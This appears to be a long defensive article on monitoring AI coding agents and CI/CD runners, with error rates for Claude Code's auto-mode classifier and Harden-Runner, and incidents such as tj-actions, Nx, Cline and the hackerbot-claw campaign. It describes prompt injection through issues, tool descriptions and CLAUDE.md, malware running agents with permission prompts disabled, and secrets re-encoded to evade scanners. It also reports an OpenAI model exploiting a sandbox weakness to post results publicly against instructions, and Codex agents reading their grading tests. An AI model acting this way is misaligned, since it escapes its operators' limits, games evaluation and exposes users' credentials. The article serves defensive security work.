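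The runs came from OpenAgentSafety, a public set of office tasks in which agents use a shell, files, a browser and a chat program, and simulated colleagues sometimes pressure them to do something unsafe. Zhang and colleagues kept only runs where two existing labels agreed, one from a program that inspected the outcome and one from a language model that read the record. They also dropped runs where the agent attempted something unsafe without completing it. These filters make the labels more reliable but probably remove many of the hardest cases. The final test had 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs, from tasks not used in the tuning.

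| Method | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Judge calls per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Rules before tuning, then judge | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Rules after tuning, then judge | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned system used 69% fewer tokens than judging every action, but it missed seven more unsafe runs. The token saving looks reliable. The false-alarm rate looks less so, because the system flagged 4 of 68 safe runs in this test but 8 of 33 (24.2%) on a separate validation set.

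The detection rate also needs correcting. Anthropic's safety filter refused some of the judge's requests because the logs contained harmful material, and the team counted each refusal as a detection. Fourteen of the tuned system's 59 detections depended on these refusals. Without them, the rate would be at least 55.6%. This is a minimum because the system stopped examining a run after a refusal.

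The benchmark used recorded runs, so the system never had to block a live action. In two small simulations, it caught all 20 attacks and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless runs. The harmless runs were an easy test because they involved so little sensitive activity that the rules triggered the judge only once.

### Error rates for Claude Code's classifier

Anthropic has published error rates for a judge that developers already use, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and searches skip the classifier, as do edits inside the project. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a quick first stage that either allows or flags them and leans towards flagging. A second stage reasons about each flagged action before deciding whether to block it.

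The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Zhang and colleagues' judge receives the agent's reasoning in full. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse on real cases of agents exceeding their instructions when it also received the explanations and output. With only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest cases but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

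Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later.

| Stage | Real tool calls blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data theft missed |
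|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage eliminates most of the false positives but roughly triples the misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

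The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 0.4% is also hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 10,000 calls were file reads and similar actions that the classifier never examines. These calls can't produce a false positive, so including them lowers the rate.

*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on besthub.dev, describes a stress test by other researchers that produced far worse figures. The test used 128 scenarios about deleting branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing build files, with requests that varied in specificity and risk. Of the 253 actions that followed, auto mode missed 81.0% of the harmful ones and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus labelled the actions, with some human checking.

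The gap between 17% and 81% comes partly from counting different things. Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier, and judging by the published rates, 51 of the 115 misses were among the actions that skipped it. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the harmful actions that did reach it. The scenarios concentrate on requests where it is debatable how much the user authorised, so whether an action is labelled "harmful" depends heavily on how the labeller reads the request. Anthropic also found most of its own misses in requests of this kind.

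In newer tests reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding exercise and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than usual, so their refusal rate may understate how careful people normally are, but this doesn't affect auto mode's 89%.

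Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on these attacks, some of which Anthropic had studied while making the changes. On unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

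Neither test included harmless actions, and Anthropic published no new false-positive rate with them. It reports that at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a blocked action. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't distinguish dangerous actions from ordinary ones blocked by mistake.

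## How does runtime monitoring work in CI/CD pipelines?

A baseline is most reliable for repetitive work, such as a CI/CD job. A workflow file in the project's repository lists the steps, and a runner carries them out each time a developer proposes a change. It typically fetches the code, installs packages and runs the tests. Nobody browses the web or tries out a new program on the same machine, so the baseline has to cover much less unrelated activity than it would on a laptop.

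The drawback is that a runner may exist for only a few minutes and then disappear with everything on it. If an alert concerns a laptop, an analyst can disconnect the machine an hour later and look for traces. By the time anybody opens an alert about a runner, the job has often ended and an attacker may already have its secrets. According to StepSecurity's *Harden-Runner*, ordinary security tools struggle on runners because runners are so short-lived and because the tools lack the workflow context to link an event to the build step that caused it.

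### A baseline of destinations

StepSecurity sells Harden-Runner, a monitor for GitHub Actions, which is GitHub's CI/CD service. On GitHub's own runners, a project adds it as the first step of each job. It records which domains and addresses each process contacts, which programs start and which files they write, and links each event to a workflow step. StepSecurity's list of recorded data doesn't include file reads, so a rule like Sysdig's for sensitive files would have no events to check.

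The baseline covers only outbound connections. StepSecurity's *Announcing Anomalous Outbound Call Detection Using Machine Learning* describes it as a model built from earlier runs of the same workflow, but customers see a simple list of destinations with dates and call counts. For a job that tests a JavaScript project, the list might contain GitHub, the npm package registry and little else.

According to StepSecurity's *Baseline*, a job's baseline is stable once the job has completed 100 runs without a change to its list of destinations, and unstable if the list changed within the last 50 runs. StepSecurity chose these thresholds, and it uses 40 and 20 runs for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service. Only a stable baseline produces alerts about new destinations.

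A test job that runs 20 times a day could reach 100 runs in five days. A nightly build would need more than three months, and a weekly release job, which is often the one that holds the publishing token, would need almost two years. StepSecurity's *Anomaly Detection* describes an alternative in which alerts begin a set number of days after the first run. With a 30-day setting, the weekly job would get alerts much sooner, but its baseline would come from four or five runs.

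Every legitimate new destination restarts the count towards a stable baseline, and a malicious one apparently does too. In *When 'Changed Files' Changed Everything*, Kurmi (2025) describes a demonstration in which a job's baseline became unstable after an attack made the job contact a new host. If the published rules apply literally, the job could contact a second new host soon afterwards without raising an alert.

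### Audit mode and block mode

In audit mode, Harden-Runner records connections and raises alerts but lets almost all traffic through. In block mode, it enforces one of the two kinds of list described in StepSecurity's *Policy Store*. An allow list names the only destinations a job may contact. A deny list, which StepSecurity added in August 2026, blocks the destinations it names and allows all others.

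StepSecurity recommends starting in audit mode, reviewing the allow list that Harden-Runner generates from the observed traffic, and switching to block mode. But *Introducing deny list egress policies for Harden-Runner* (Kumar, 2026) reports that many workflows stay in audit mode for months. A job usually contacts more hosts than its owners expect, and the build fails if the allow list omits one of them. The security team may want the restriction, but another team has to deal with the broken builds.

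A deny list is quicker to set up because nobody has to know everything the job needs, but it is much weaker against theft because an attacker can choose a destination that isn't on it.

### A new destination or a known bad one

Harden-Runner has separate alerts for outbound connections to destinations that are new to the job and to destinations that StepSecurity already knows to be malicious. The first alert compares the connection with the job's history, which is behavioural detection against a baseline. The second checks the destination against a list of domains and addresses from active attacks, which is signature matching. StepSecurity's *Detections* also describes a third alert, for a process that reads the memory of Runner.Worker, the program that holds a job's decrypted secrets while the job runs. This alert uses a fixed behavioural rule, so it doesn't need the job's history or a list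 of malicious destinations.

| | New destination | Known bad destination | Read of Runner.Worker's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the event with | The job's earlier destinations | StepSecurity's block list | A fixed rule |
| Works on a job's first run | No | Yes | Yes |
| Response in audit mode | Alert | Block | Alert |
| Main gap | Theft through a familiar destination | A destination nobody has reported | Theft of secrets stored elsewhere |

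Harden-Runner blocks known malicious destinations in either mode, even though audit mode otherwise allows connections. A customer's allow list can't override this block, because otherwise an attacker who edited a workflow could approve the malicious server. When StepSecurity's analysts add a malicious address, all protected workflows block it without needing an update. According to the feature table in the same documentation, this blocking is available only on Linux and macOS runners.

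The memory rule works only on Linux. StepSecurity says the rule has a very low false-positive rate because legitimate workflows have no reason to read that memory, but gives no figure. On one kind of self-hosted runner, customers can have Harden-Runner end the job as soon as the rule matches. Ending the job suits a short-lived machine better than sending an alert, provided the job ends before the secrets leave the machine.

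### The tj-actions compromise

A GitHub action is a reusable step that a workflow downloads from another repository. The `tj-actions/changed-files` action lists the files that a proposed change affects, and over 23,000 repositories used it. In March 2025, attackers changed its version tags, which most workflows use to select a release, to point to malicious code. Workflows that used those tags then ran the attackers' code, although nobody had edited the workflow files.

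The code downloaded a script that read Runner.Worker's memory, then printed the secrets it found there to the job's build log. It encoded them twice to get past the filter GitHub uses to hide secrets in logs. Anyone can read the logs of a public repository, so the attackers didn't need a server of their own to receive the data.

*Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025) reported the compromise on 14 March. Harden-Runner had raised an alert because jobs were connecting to `gist.githubusercontent.com`, where the script was stored. GitHub owns this domain and uses it to serve text and code snippets that users publish. A domain blocklist could hardly include it, and Kurmi argues that most EDR products would have trusted it because of its good reputation. Harden-Runner's baseline did not depend on reputation, so it was enough that these jobs had never contacted the domain before.

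Sharma and Kurmi both work for StepSecurity, which sells the tool, so their account needs checking. OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), a copy of a GitHub-reviewed advisory, credits StepSecurity's anomaly detection with finding the attack and names the same domain. But it is less independent than it seems, because much of its description closely follows Sharma's post and it links to StepSecurity's own reproduction of the attack. *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, confirms the compromise and the kinds of secret exposed. *CVE-2025-30066 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, NVD, confirms that the attackers altered the tags and dates the exposure to 14 and 15 March. Neither credits anyone with the discovery. The attack is therefore well established, but the account of how it was discovered,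 though plausible, comes mainly from StepSecurity.

The alert did not stop the leaks. According to Kurmi, StepSecurity confirmed the compromise at 17:00 UTC and notified the community at 20:00, but GitHub did not remove the action until 14:00 the next day, 21 hours after the confirmation. A job in audit mode would still have downloaded the script and printed its secrets, though its owners would have known to replace them. An allow list without the gist domain would have blocked the download.

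The detection also depended on the attackers' decision to fetch the script over a new connection. The stolen secrets left through the build log, which is part of every job. If the attackers had included the script in the action itself, the job would not have needed to contact any new destination. Kurmi lists embedding code to avoid network connections among the attackers' evasion techniques. The memory rule would apply whether the script was fetched or embedded.

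### A harmless change at GitHub

Six weeks later, a harmless change triggered the same kind of alert. *Harden-Runner Detects New Traffic to release-assets.githubusercontent.com Across Multiple Customers* (Akhigbe, 2025) describes how Harden-Runner began flagging connections to `release-assets.githubusercontent.com` in several customers' workflows at 16:00 UTC on 28 April 2025. StepSecurity's engineers suspected a change at GitHub and opened a support ticket. GitHub replied that it had begun serving release downloads from the new address and planned to keep doing so. StepSecurity then added the address to its baselines and notified customers who maintain strict allow lists.

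Both alerts concerned an unfamiliar subdomain of `githubusercontent.com`. Akhigbe takes its simultaneous appearance across several organisations as a sign that shared infrastructure had changed, but a compromised action with thousands of users would produce the same pattern. In April, ordinary build tools such as `node`, `terraform` and `go` made the connections while downloading packages. This suggests the traffic was legitimate, though a malicious npm package would also run under `node` at that stage. GitHub's reply settled the question more conclusively than any record from the runners could have.

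A wildcard in the allow list would have prevented the April alarm. GitHub's published list of its addresses includes `*.githubusercontent.com`, which covers all the subdomains, and a team could copy that entry. The team's downloads would have continued in April, but its jobs could also have fetched the attackers' script in March. With a strict list that allowed only the old download address, a job in block mode would probably have failed until somebody added the new one.

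Other alerts of this kind weren't caused by attacks either. In February 2025, Sharma (2025) traced one to a Docker domain missing from Docker's own list of required addresses, and Docker added it. In another case, StepSecurity reports that runners contacted Microsoft Defender, a security product, because of a configuration error at GitHub, which GitHub corrected.

StepSecurity's *How should I reduce the number of Harden-Runner anomalous endpoint alerts* lists routine causes of these alerts, including dependency updates, rarely used workflows and download services that rotate their subdomains. It says established deployments usually see fewer than five new alerts per repository per week. For a company with 200 repositories, that could still mean several hundred a week. The guide suggests using patterns such as `*.amazonaws.com` to suppress alerts about rotating addresses. But anyone can rent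 storage from Amazon, so that pattern could also suppress an alert about data going to an attacker's account.

### When an agent runs inside the job

Some projects now run an AI agent as one of the job's steps, for example to sort incoming bug reports or review proposed changes. The workflow file is the same each time, but the agent's commands depend on what it reads.

Destinations may make a more stable baseline than commands. An agent that only reads and labels issues might search different files on every run, yet contact only GitHub and its model provider. After 100 issues, its baseline could be stable. An agent that repairs failing builds is harder to monitor because it may consult new documentation sites or install packages from unfamiliar hosts. Each new host restarts the count, so the job may never qualify for new-destination alerts. An allow list, which Magallon recommends for agents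 in containers, would still work, but it would limit which repairs the agent could attempt.

Even a stable baseline won't reveal theft through a service that the agent has to use. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* describes a flaw that researcher RyotaK reported to Anthropic in January 2026. Hidden instructions in an issue could make Claude read credentials from its own process's settings and post them in the issue. The stolen data would have gone to GitHub, where the agent also posts its legitimate replies. Anthropic fixed the main flaw within four days.

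Conventional malware can use the same route. Kumar describes an attack called Sha1-Hulud that stored stolen credentials in new public GitHub repositories, and notes that no CI deny list would include `github.com`. On Linux, Harden-Runner can log the method, host and path of each web request, so an analyst could notice a job creating a repository when it normally only downloads code. This log is less useful for detecting attacks that use the flaw in Claude's action, because posting to an issue is a normal part of the agent's work and the log doesn't contain the text of the post.

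### A stolen publishing token at Cline

Cline, which makes a coding agent, had a workflow that started Claude whenever somebody opened an issue in its repository. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the researcher Adnan Khan, who found that attackers could use prompt injection to steal the repository's authentication tokens, because Claude had access to the repository and a broad set of tools. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown actor reportedly did this and also tampered with GitHub's cache, which stores files from one job for use in later ones.

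*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) confirms that somebody used a stolen npm token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program on 17 February 2026. The new version installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline withdrew support for the release and revoked the token the same day. StepSecurity estimated about 4,000 downloads in eight hours, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The Next Web reports this as 4,000 developer systems, but some downloads may have been repeats or build jobs.

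A monitor on the runner could have detected the theft if the injected commands contacted a new host. The cache is a GitHub service that ordinary jobs use, so tampering with it might not involve a new host. Once the attacker had the token, they could publish the package from any other computer, and a monitor on Cline's runners would not record it.

The package would have been hard to detect with malware signatures. GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reports that the attacker added only an install script and left the program unchanged from the previous release. OpenClaw was a legitimate package, so its hash would not have been on a malware list. A comparison with earlier releases could have flagged the new script before anybody ran it. Users could also have noticed that the release had no attestation, a signed record of how and where a package was built. The Hacker News quotes the missing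 attestation as a warning sign.

A kernel sensor on a machine where somebody installed the package could have recorded one npm installation starting another. A destination baseline would have been less helpful, because npm normally downloads both packages from the same registry. Microsoft's threat intelligence team noticed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to Briefly. One unexpected installation is easy to overlook, but a company with data from many machines can notice an increase.

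### The hackerbot-claw campaign

Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw searched public repositories for vulnerable workflows and attacked at least seven of the repositories. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the targets had workflows that could access the project's secrets and would run an outsider's code or treat an outsider's text as a command. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, reconstructed the results of the attacks from build logs and other public records.

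| Project | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Code ran and a token with write access was lost | The altered check ran successfully |
| Akri | Code ran | The altered script's step succeeded |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Code probably ran | A step that should take milliseconds lasted 2 minutes 38 seconds |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | Code probably ran | A gap of about 2.5 minutes in the log |
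| ambient-code/platform | Claude refused the injected instructions | Claude's published reviews |
| Trivy | Token stolen and repository taken over | Build log and the owner's disclosure |
| RustPython | An injected command started but failed | An error in the log |

Sharma gives the number of successful attacks as four, five or six in different places, presumably because of the probable and partial cases.

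According to Sharma, every attack depended on a connection to one domain belonging to the attacker, so Harden-Runner would have detected or blocked them all. This is convincing for most of the targets. An allow list would have blocked the first connection attempt, because none of these projects had any reason to contact that domain. A block list could have protected later targets once someone reported the domain, even though the attacker changed the rest of the web address during the campaign. But Sharma's evidence for the claim is a demonstration run, not a record of Harden-Runner stopping the bot at one of these projects.

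The claim also doesn't fit the attack on ambient-code, the only one aimed at an AI agent. The bot replaced `CLAUDE.md`, a file of project instructions that Claude Code loads, with instructions to alter the project's documentation, save the change to the repository and post a false approval. All of this could be done through GitHub, and Sharma describes no connection to the bot's domain in this attack. A monitor that checks only destinations would probably have found nothing unusual.

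Claude recognised the injection in both of the bot's attempts and warned the maintainers. The workflow also restricted Claude to a few commands, so it couldn't have changed the files even if it had followed the injected instructions, but it could still have posted the false approval as a comment. In the Cline incident, injection reportedly succeeded against another Claude workflow, which is a reason not to rely on the model's refusal.

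Several attacks also made build steps run unusually long. Harden-Runner records when each step starts and ends, but none of its published detections uses the duration. Comparing step times with a baseline might have flagged the Microsoft and Datadog jobs without any network data, though slow downloads and busy servers would cause false alarms.

The Trivy attack shows how little time people may have to act on an alert. The workflow ran the attacker's code at 03:28 UTC on a Saturday, and the attacker used the stolen token 19 minutes later to change the repository. According to the repository's owner, Aqua Security, the attacker then made the repository private, deleted years of releases and published a suspicious extension for a code editor. To prevent this with an alert alone, somebody would have had to read the alert, identify the stolen token and revoke that token within those 19 minutes.

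After the runner is deleted, a different monitor can watch for use of the stolen token. StepSecurity now checks GitHub's audit log for tokens used from a new country, or at ten or more times their usual hourly rate with at least 30 events in the hour. This requires GitHub's enterprise product and a learning period for each token. StepSecurity reads the log every 15 minutes, so the thief may be able to use the token for that long before the first alert.

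## Does behavioural monitoring catch misuse whatever the attack vector?

Attackers can gain influence over an agent's tools through a poisoned package, a hidden instruction or a stolen token, and they keep finding new routes. Hernández and Lo Prete argue that a monitor can ignore the route. They based their rules on what a process does, because different attacks "may converge at the same outcome", such as an agent opening a file it shouldn't. The argument has three premises:

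1. Whatever the attack vector, an attack has to act on a system to do harm.
2. A monitor can record those actions.
3. Those actions differ from the actions of legitimate work.

If all three hold, a rule about actions can catch an attack that starts in a way nobody has seen before. Hernández and Lo Prete accept that monitoring can't observe the injection itself, because it happens inside the language model and the kernel has no record of it. Their argument requires only that the consequences are visible.

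### The Nx compromise

Nx is a tool for building JavaScript projects, with about 6 million installations a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published versions of it that stole credentials. According to Nx's own account, Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* (2025), the attackers got the publishing token by opening a pull request with shell commands in its title. One of Nx's automated workflows ran the title as code, and the commands started the publishing workflow with an altered script that sent the token to the attackers. According to Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025), Claude Code probably generated the flawed workflow.

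The first malicious version appeared at 22:32 UTC, and seven more versions of the main package followed in about two hours. A user warned the Nx team at 00:30, and npm removed the packages at 02:44. Nx puts the exposure at four hours, which fits these times. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, gives over five hours, apparently counting until Nx revoked the compromised account at 03:52. Some victims were compromised without choosing to install anything, because an Nx extension for code editors ran the latest version of the package to check its version number.

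npm ran the malware automatically at the end of each installation. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, analysed the script, which did nothing on Windows. On other systems, it copied the environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts, often including secrets), obtained a token from GitHub's command-line tool and read npm's settings file. It then tried to launch Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q with their permission prompts disabled, and told them to list files likely to contain secrets.

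The AI tools only had to write a list of file paths. The script itself opened the listed files, created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded everything there. It also added a shutdown command to the shell's start-up files, so opening a new terminal could switch the computer off. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025), the entry for the attack in a public vulnerability database, confirms the theft and the uploads.

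Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* measured the damage from the leaked data. More than 1,700 users had secrets exposed, and Wiz collected data on over 1,000 of them. About half the victims had at least one of the three AI tools installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini CLI's default limits on which folders it may read blocked almost a quarter of its searches. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

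The AI step succeeded in under a quarter of cases. The roughly 20,000 files it helped steal contained fewer than 100 valid secrets, compared with over 2,000 in the whole leak. The ordinary theft of GitHub tokens did more harm. Almost 90% of the leaked tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took the public repositories down. Attackers used stolen tokens to publish more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts, and later over 500 more from one organisation.

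### What a monitor could have recorded

Malware of this kind had not called a victim's AI tools before. The table lists each step of the script, what a kernel sensor could have recorded of it, and whether a legitimate installation might produce the same record.

| Step | Possible record | Normal during an installation? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies environment variables | None, because a process can read its own without a system call | Yes |
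| Reads npm's settings | `node` opens `~/.npmrc` | Yes, npm does this itself |
| Gets the GitHub token | The install script starts `gh auth token` | Rarely |
| Launches an AI tool | An agent starts under npm with its prompts disabled | Rarely |
| Has the tool search for files | The agent lists folders far outside the project | Rarely |
| Reads the listed files | `node` opens an SSH key | Rarely |
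| Uploads the data | A connection to `api.github.com` | Sometimes |
| Sabotages the terminal | A write to `~/.bashrc` or `~/.zshrc` | Sometimes |

Several of these records would justify an alert on their own. Hernández and Lo Prete's rule for disabled safety controls matches options like the one the malware used with Claude Code. The parent process makes the alert more convincing, since people normally start an agent from a terminal or an editor rather than from a package installation.

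The rule for sensitive files, however, could have missed the theft because it covers only agents and their descendants. In the Nx attack, the script started the agent and then opened the files itself, so the rule would have matched only if the developer's own agent had run `npm install`. Removing the ancestry condition would fix this, but the rule would then apply to every program on the machine.

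Kurmi ran one of the malicious versions in a GitHub workflow with Harden-Runner, which recorded the chain from `npm install` to the script to `gh auth token` and flagged the connection to `api.github.com` as unusual. The product's seller ran this demonstration after the attack was public. The network alert also depended on the job's history, because a job that already uses GitHub's API would have that address in its baseline.

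The early warnings that Nx and its researchers describe came from inspecting the packages, not their behaviour. Strumpflohner says Nx detected the attack because the packages lacked an attestation. Gooding and colleagues say their company's package scanner flagged the versions shortly after publication. The Nx compromise supports the first two premises well, since a new technique led to mostly familiar and visible actions, but it doesn't show how many monitors in use that night would have raised an alert.

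### One file created in three ways

Premise 2 is harder to satisfy when an agent can reach the same result with different tools. Griggs, in *Commanding attention*, tested this at Red Canary, a security company. Griggs ran Claude Code on Linux with the company's eBPF-based sensor and had the agent create a file in the home directory, a simple test modelled on the Nx attack. The agent did this in three ways:

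- With a built-in tool, the sensor recorded Claude's own process creating the file.
- With a local MCP server, a Python process created the file, and its chain of parents led back to Claude.
- With an MCP server on a second machine, the first machine's sensor recorded only a connection from Claude's process. The second machine's sensor recorded a Python process creating the file, with nothing in its ancestry to link it to Claude.

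A rule for files that Claude's own process creates would catch the first case. Adding process ancestry would also catch the second. Detecting the third would require a sensor on the other machine, which is impossible if an outside company runs the server. Griggs also points out that the same prompt can lead to different tools on different computers, because the model chooses among the tools available. The record can therefore differ even when the attack vector is the same.

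An update to the agent can also change the record. Claude Code appeared as a `node` process in Griggs's autumn 2025 tests, but as a Bun program in Hernández and Lo Prete's March 2026 article.

The result would be better for theft of an SSH key. The key is in a file on the developer's machine, so a process there has to open that file before any server, local or remote, can receive the key. A rule tied to the file would work in all three cases if it covered the process that opened it. This is the strongest form of vector independence, because the attacker can choose the tools but not where the developer keeps the key. This approach works less well for secrets in environment variables, which the Nx script could copy from its own memory.

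### Three other vectors

A hostile MCP server can influence an agent before the agent uses any of the server's tools, because the harness gives the model a description of each tool, and that description can contain instructions. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a tool's description told the agent to read the cloud credentials file and pass its contents to the tool.

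An agent can also cause trouble without an attacker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which the company told a model to post its results only to Slack. The model found a benchmark's instructions to submit results on GitHub, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, and opened a public pull request.

| Vector | What misdirects the agent | Actions a monitor could record | Possible innocent explanation |
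|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile MCP server | Instructions in a tool's description | The agent opens a credentials file, then calls the server's tool | The agent is repairing a cloud login |
| Hidden text in a repository | Instructions in a file or issue | A key read and an upload, or an edit and a pull request | The developer asked for that change |
| Agent exceeding its task | Persistence or conflicting instructions, with no attacker | Repeated attempts to pass a restriction, then contact with an outside service | The agent is working around a fault |

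The case in the first row ends in a credential read, as the Nx attack did, so one well-written rule could cover both. Hidden text may lead to the same read, but it can also lead to actions that no rule about credentials would match.

When an agent exceeds its task, each step may look acceptable on its own. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents, its new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and it judged the missed ones to be low in severity. OpenAI did not publish a detection rate.

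Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, found that agents sometimes do things unrelated to their tasks. They recorded the system calls of OpenAI's Codex while it worked on 77 tasks with three models, running each task three times. In 88 combinations of task and model, every run passed the task's tests. Two of the researchers inspected these 88 and found unrelated activity in 16 (18%). The agent contacted a service that the task didn't call for in eight of the 16, explored the machine in five, and read the tests that would grade its work in six.

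Each of these activities appeared in the recorded system calls, so premise 2 held, but the activities were difficult to interpret. A test file isn't secret in the way that an SSH key is, and reading one is a normal step in repairing software. Doing so was improper here only because the tests were also used to grade the agent. The researchers used their own judgement to decide this, and sometimes consulted the agent's log when the agent's purpose was unclear.

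### Harm through permitted actions

In June 2026, Microsoft reported a clearer failure of premise 3. An AI bot in a copy of a large documentation project responded to new issues, and it could search the repository, read files and open pull requests. An attacker posted an issue that looked like a feature request but contained detailed instructions for the bot. The bot found the right page, added hidden code and opened a pull request.

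If somebody had accepted the change and published the page, the hidden code would have run in readers' browsers and sent their login sessions to the attacker. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to find out what worked before trying it elsewhere.

The maintainers had given the bot all three tools, and it used them in the order an honest request would require. A kernel sensor on the bot's machine could have recorded a search, some file access and a connection to GitHub, none of them unusual. The harmful part was the text of the change, and the damage would have occurred on the readers' computers, which a monitor on the bot's machine does not cover. This also limits premise 1, because an attack has to act on some system but may do its damage on one that nobody is monitoring.

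Inspecting the artefact would have been more useful here than monitoring the agent's actions. A text pattern might have matched the concealed code, and a careful reviewer could have noticed it before accepting the change.

When a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of the wrong person, security researchers call it the confused deputy problem. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) warns that an action's technical success doesn't prove that anyone authorised it, and that unusual behaviour doesn't prove malicious intent. It proposes comparing each action with an explicit record of who may use which tool, on whose behalf, on what data, when and, where relevant, for what purpose. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper doesn't test how well it detects attacks.

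Even with such a record, the documentation bot would be a difficult case, because its job was to edit the documentation in response to strangers' requests, and it did that. A monitor would have to compare the content of the edit with the request, and in this attack the request asked for the harmful edit.

Microsoft's second case concerned credentials, where behavioural rules are normally stronger. The version of Claude Code that runs in GitHub workflows could sandbox shell commands and remove secrets from their environment variables. But the Read tool runs inside the harness's own process, which had no such protection and still held the secrets. In a laboratory test, Microsoft used injected text to make the agent read an API key through that tool. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 5 May 2026, six days after Microsoft reported it.

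The injected text also had the agent alter the key slightly before repeating it, so GitHub's scanner, which hides text in known credential formats, didn't recognise it. Changing the text defeated a signature, as it did in the skill-file tests, but the agent still had to obtain the original key first.

A monitor that checked only shell commands would have had the same gap as Anthropic's protection. A hook on the Read tool could have recorded the request, and a kernel sensor could have recorded the harness opening the file. But the agent read the key from a special file in which Linux exposes a process's environment variables, so a rule that listed only the usual credential files, such as SSH keys and cloud credentials, would not have matched. Detecting credential access regardless of the vector therefore requires a fairly complete list of the places where a process can obtain each secret,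 and a sensor on each path to them.

### Five kinds of harm from one vector

Bühler and colleagues also tested whether general rules about system calls could detect attacks hidden in skill files. They took one attack from each of five categories: stealing data, destroying data, disrupting a service, installing malware and creating a backdoor. In each attack, the skill's instructions told the agent to run a script that did the harm.

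They ran Codex in an isolated virtual machine, with Falco checking its system calls against four groups of rules:

- reads of credentials and other secrets
- changes to files outside the project's workspace
- programs run from untrusted locations or gaining extra privileges
- connections to hosts outside an allow list

The rules permitted reading and writing inside the workspace. The team ran each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it, for 50 runs in total. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. The rules caught 14 of these 18 attacks (78%) and raised no alert in the other 32 runs.

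All four misses involved the backdoor, which added an attacker's server to the project's list of places to send code. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, keeps this list in a settings file inside the workspace, where the rules allowed changes. The agent never sent code to the new address, so it made no suspicious connection. The change would do harm only if somebody later used that address, perhaps in a different session.

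The result is good evidence that the same rules can cover quite different kinds of harm. It is weaker evidence that they work whatever the attack vector, because every attack arrived in a skill file. Griggs's test examined this more directly by varying the route, but it used a single harmless outcome. The 78% is rough because it comes from repeated runs of only five attacks. The virtual machine had little else running on it, and the allow list could be short. On a developer's laptop, legitimate work goes outside the workspace more often.

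In all four attacks that the rules caught, the agent crossed a boundary that its task gave it no reason to cross. Monitoring can detect this kind of outcome regardless of the vector. If renaming a function never requires the developer's SSH key, an alert is justified when the agent opens the key, whether the cause was a package, an MCP server or a hidden comment. Detection is weak when the task normally includes the harmful action, as it did for the documentation bot. To catch the backdoor, Bühler and colleagues suggest a custom rule that would flag any new code destination in a task with no reason to add one. Such a rule would suit an agent that only runs tests, but a developer who asks an agent to set up a new repository expects it to add a new code destination.

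## How often does it raise false alarms?

A rule such as the one for new code destinations raises extra alerts, and whether a security team can tolerate them depends on how many harmless events the rule checks for every malicious one. On developers' machines, harmless events are probably so much more common that even an accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms.

### From error rates to precision

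Precision (the share of alerts that are real misuse) matters more to an analyst opening an alert than the false-positive rate does. If misuse is rare enough, a monitor with a very low false-positive rate can still have very low precision.

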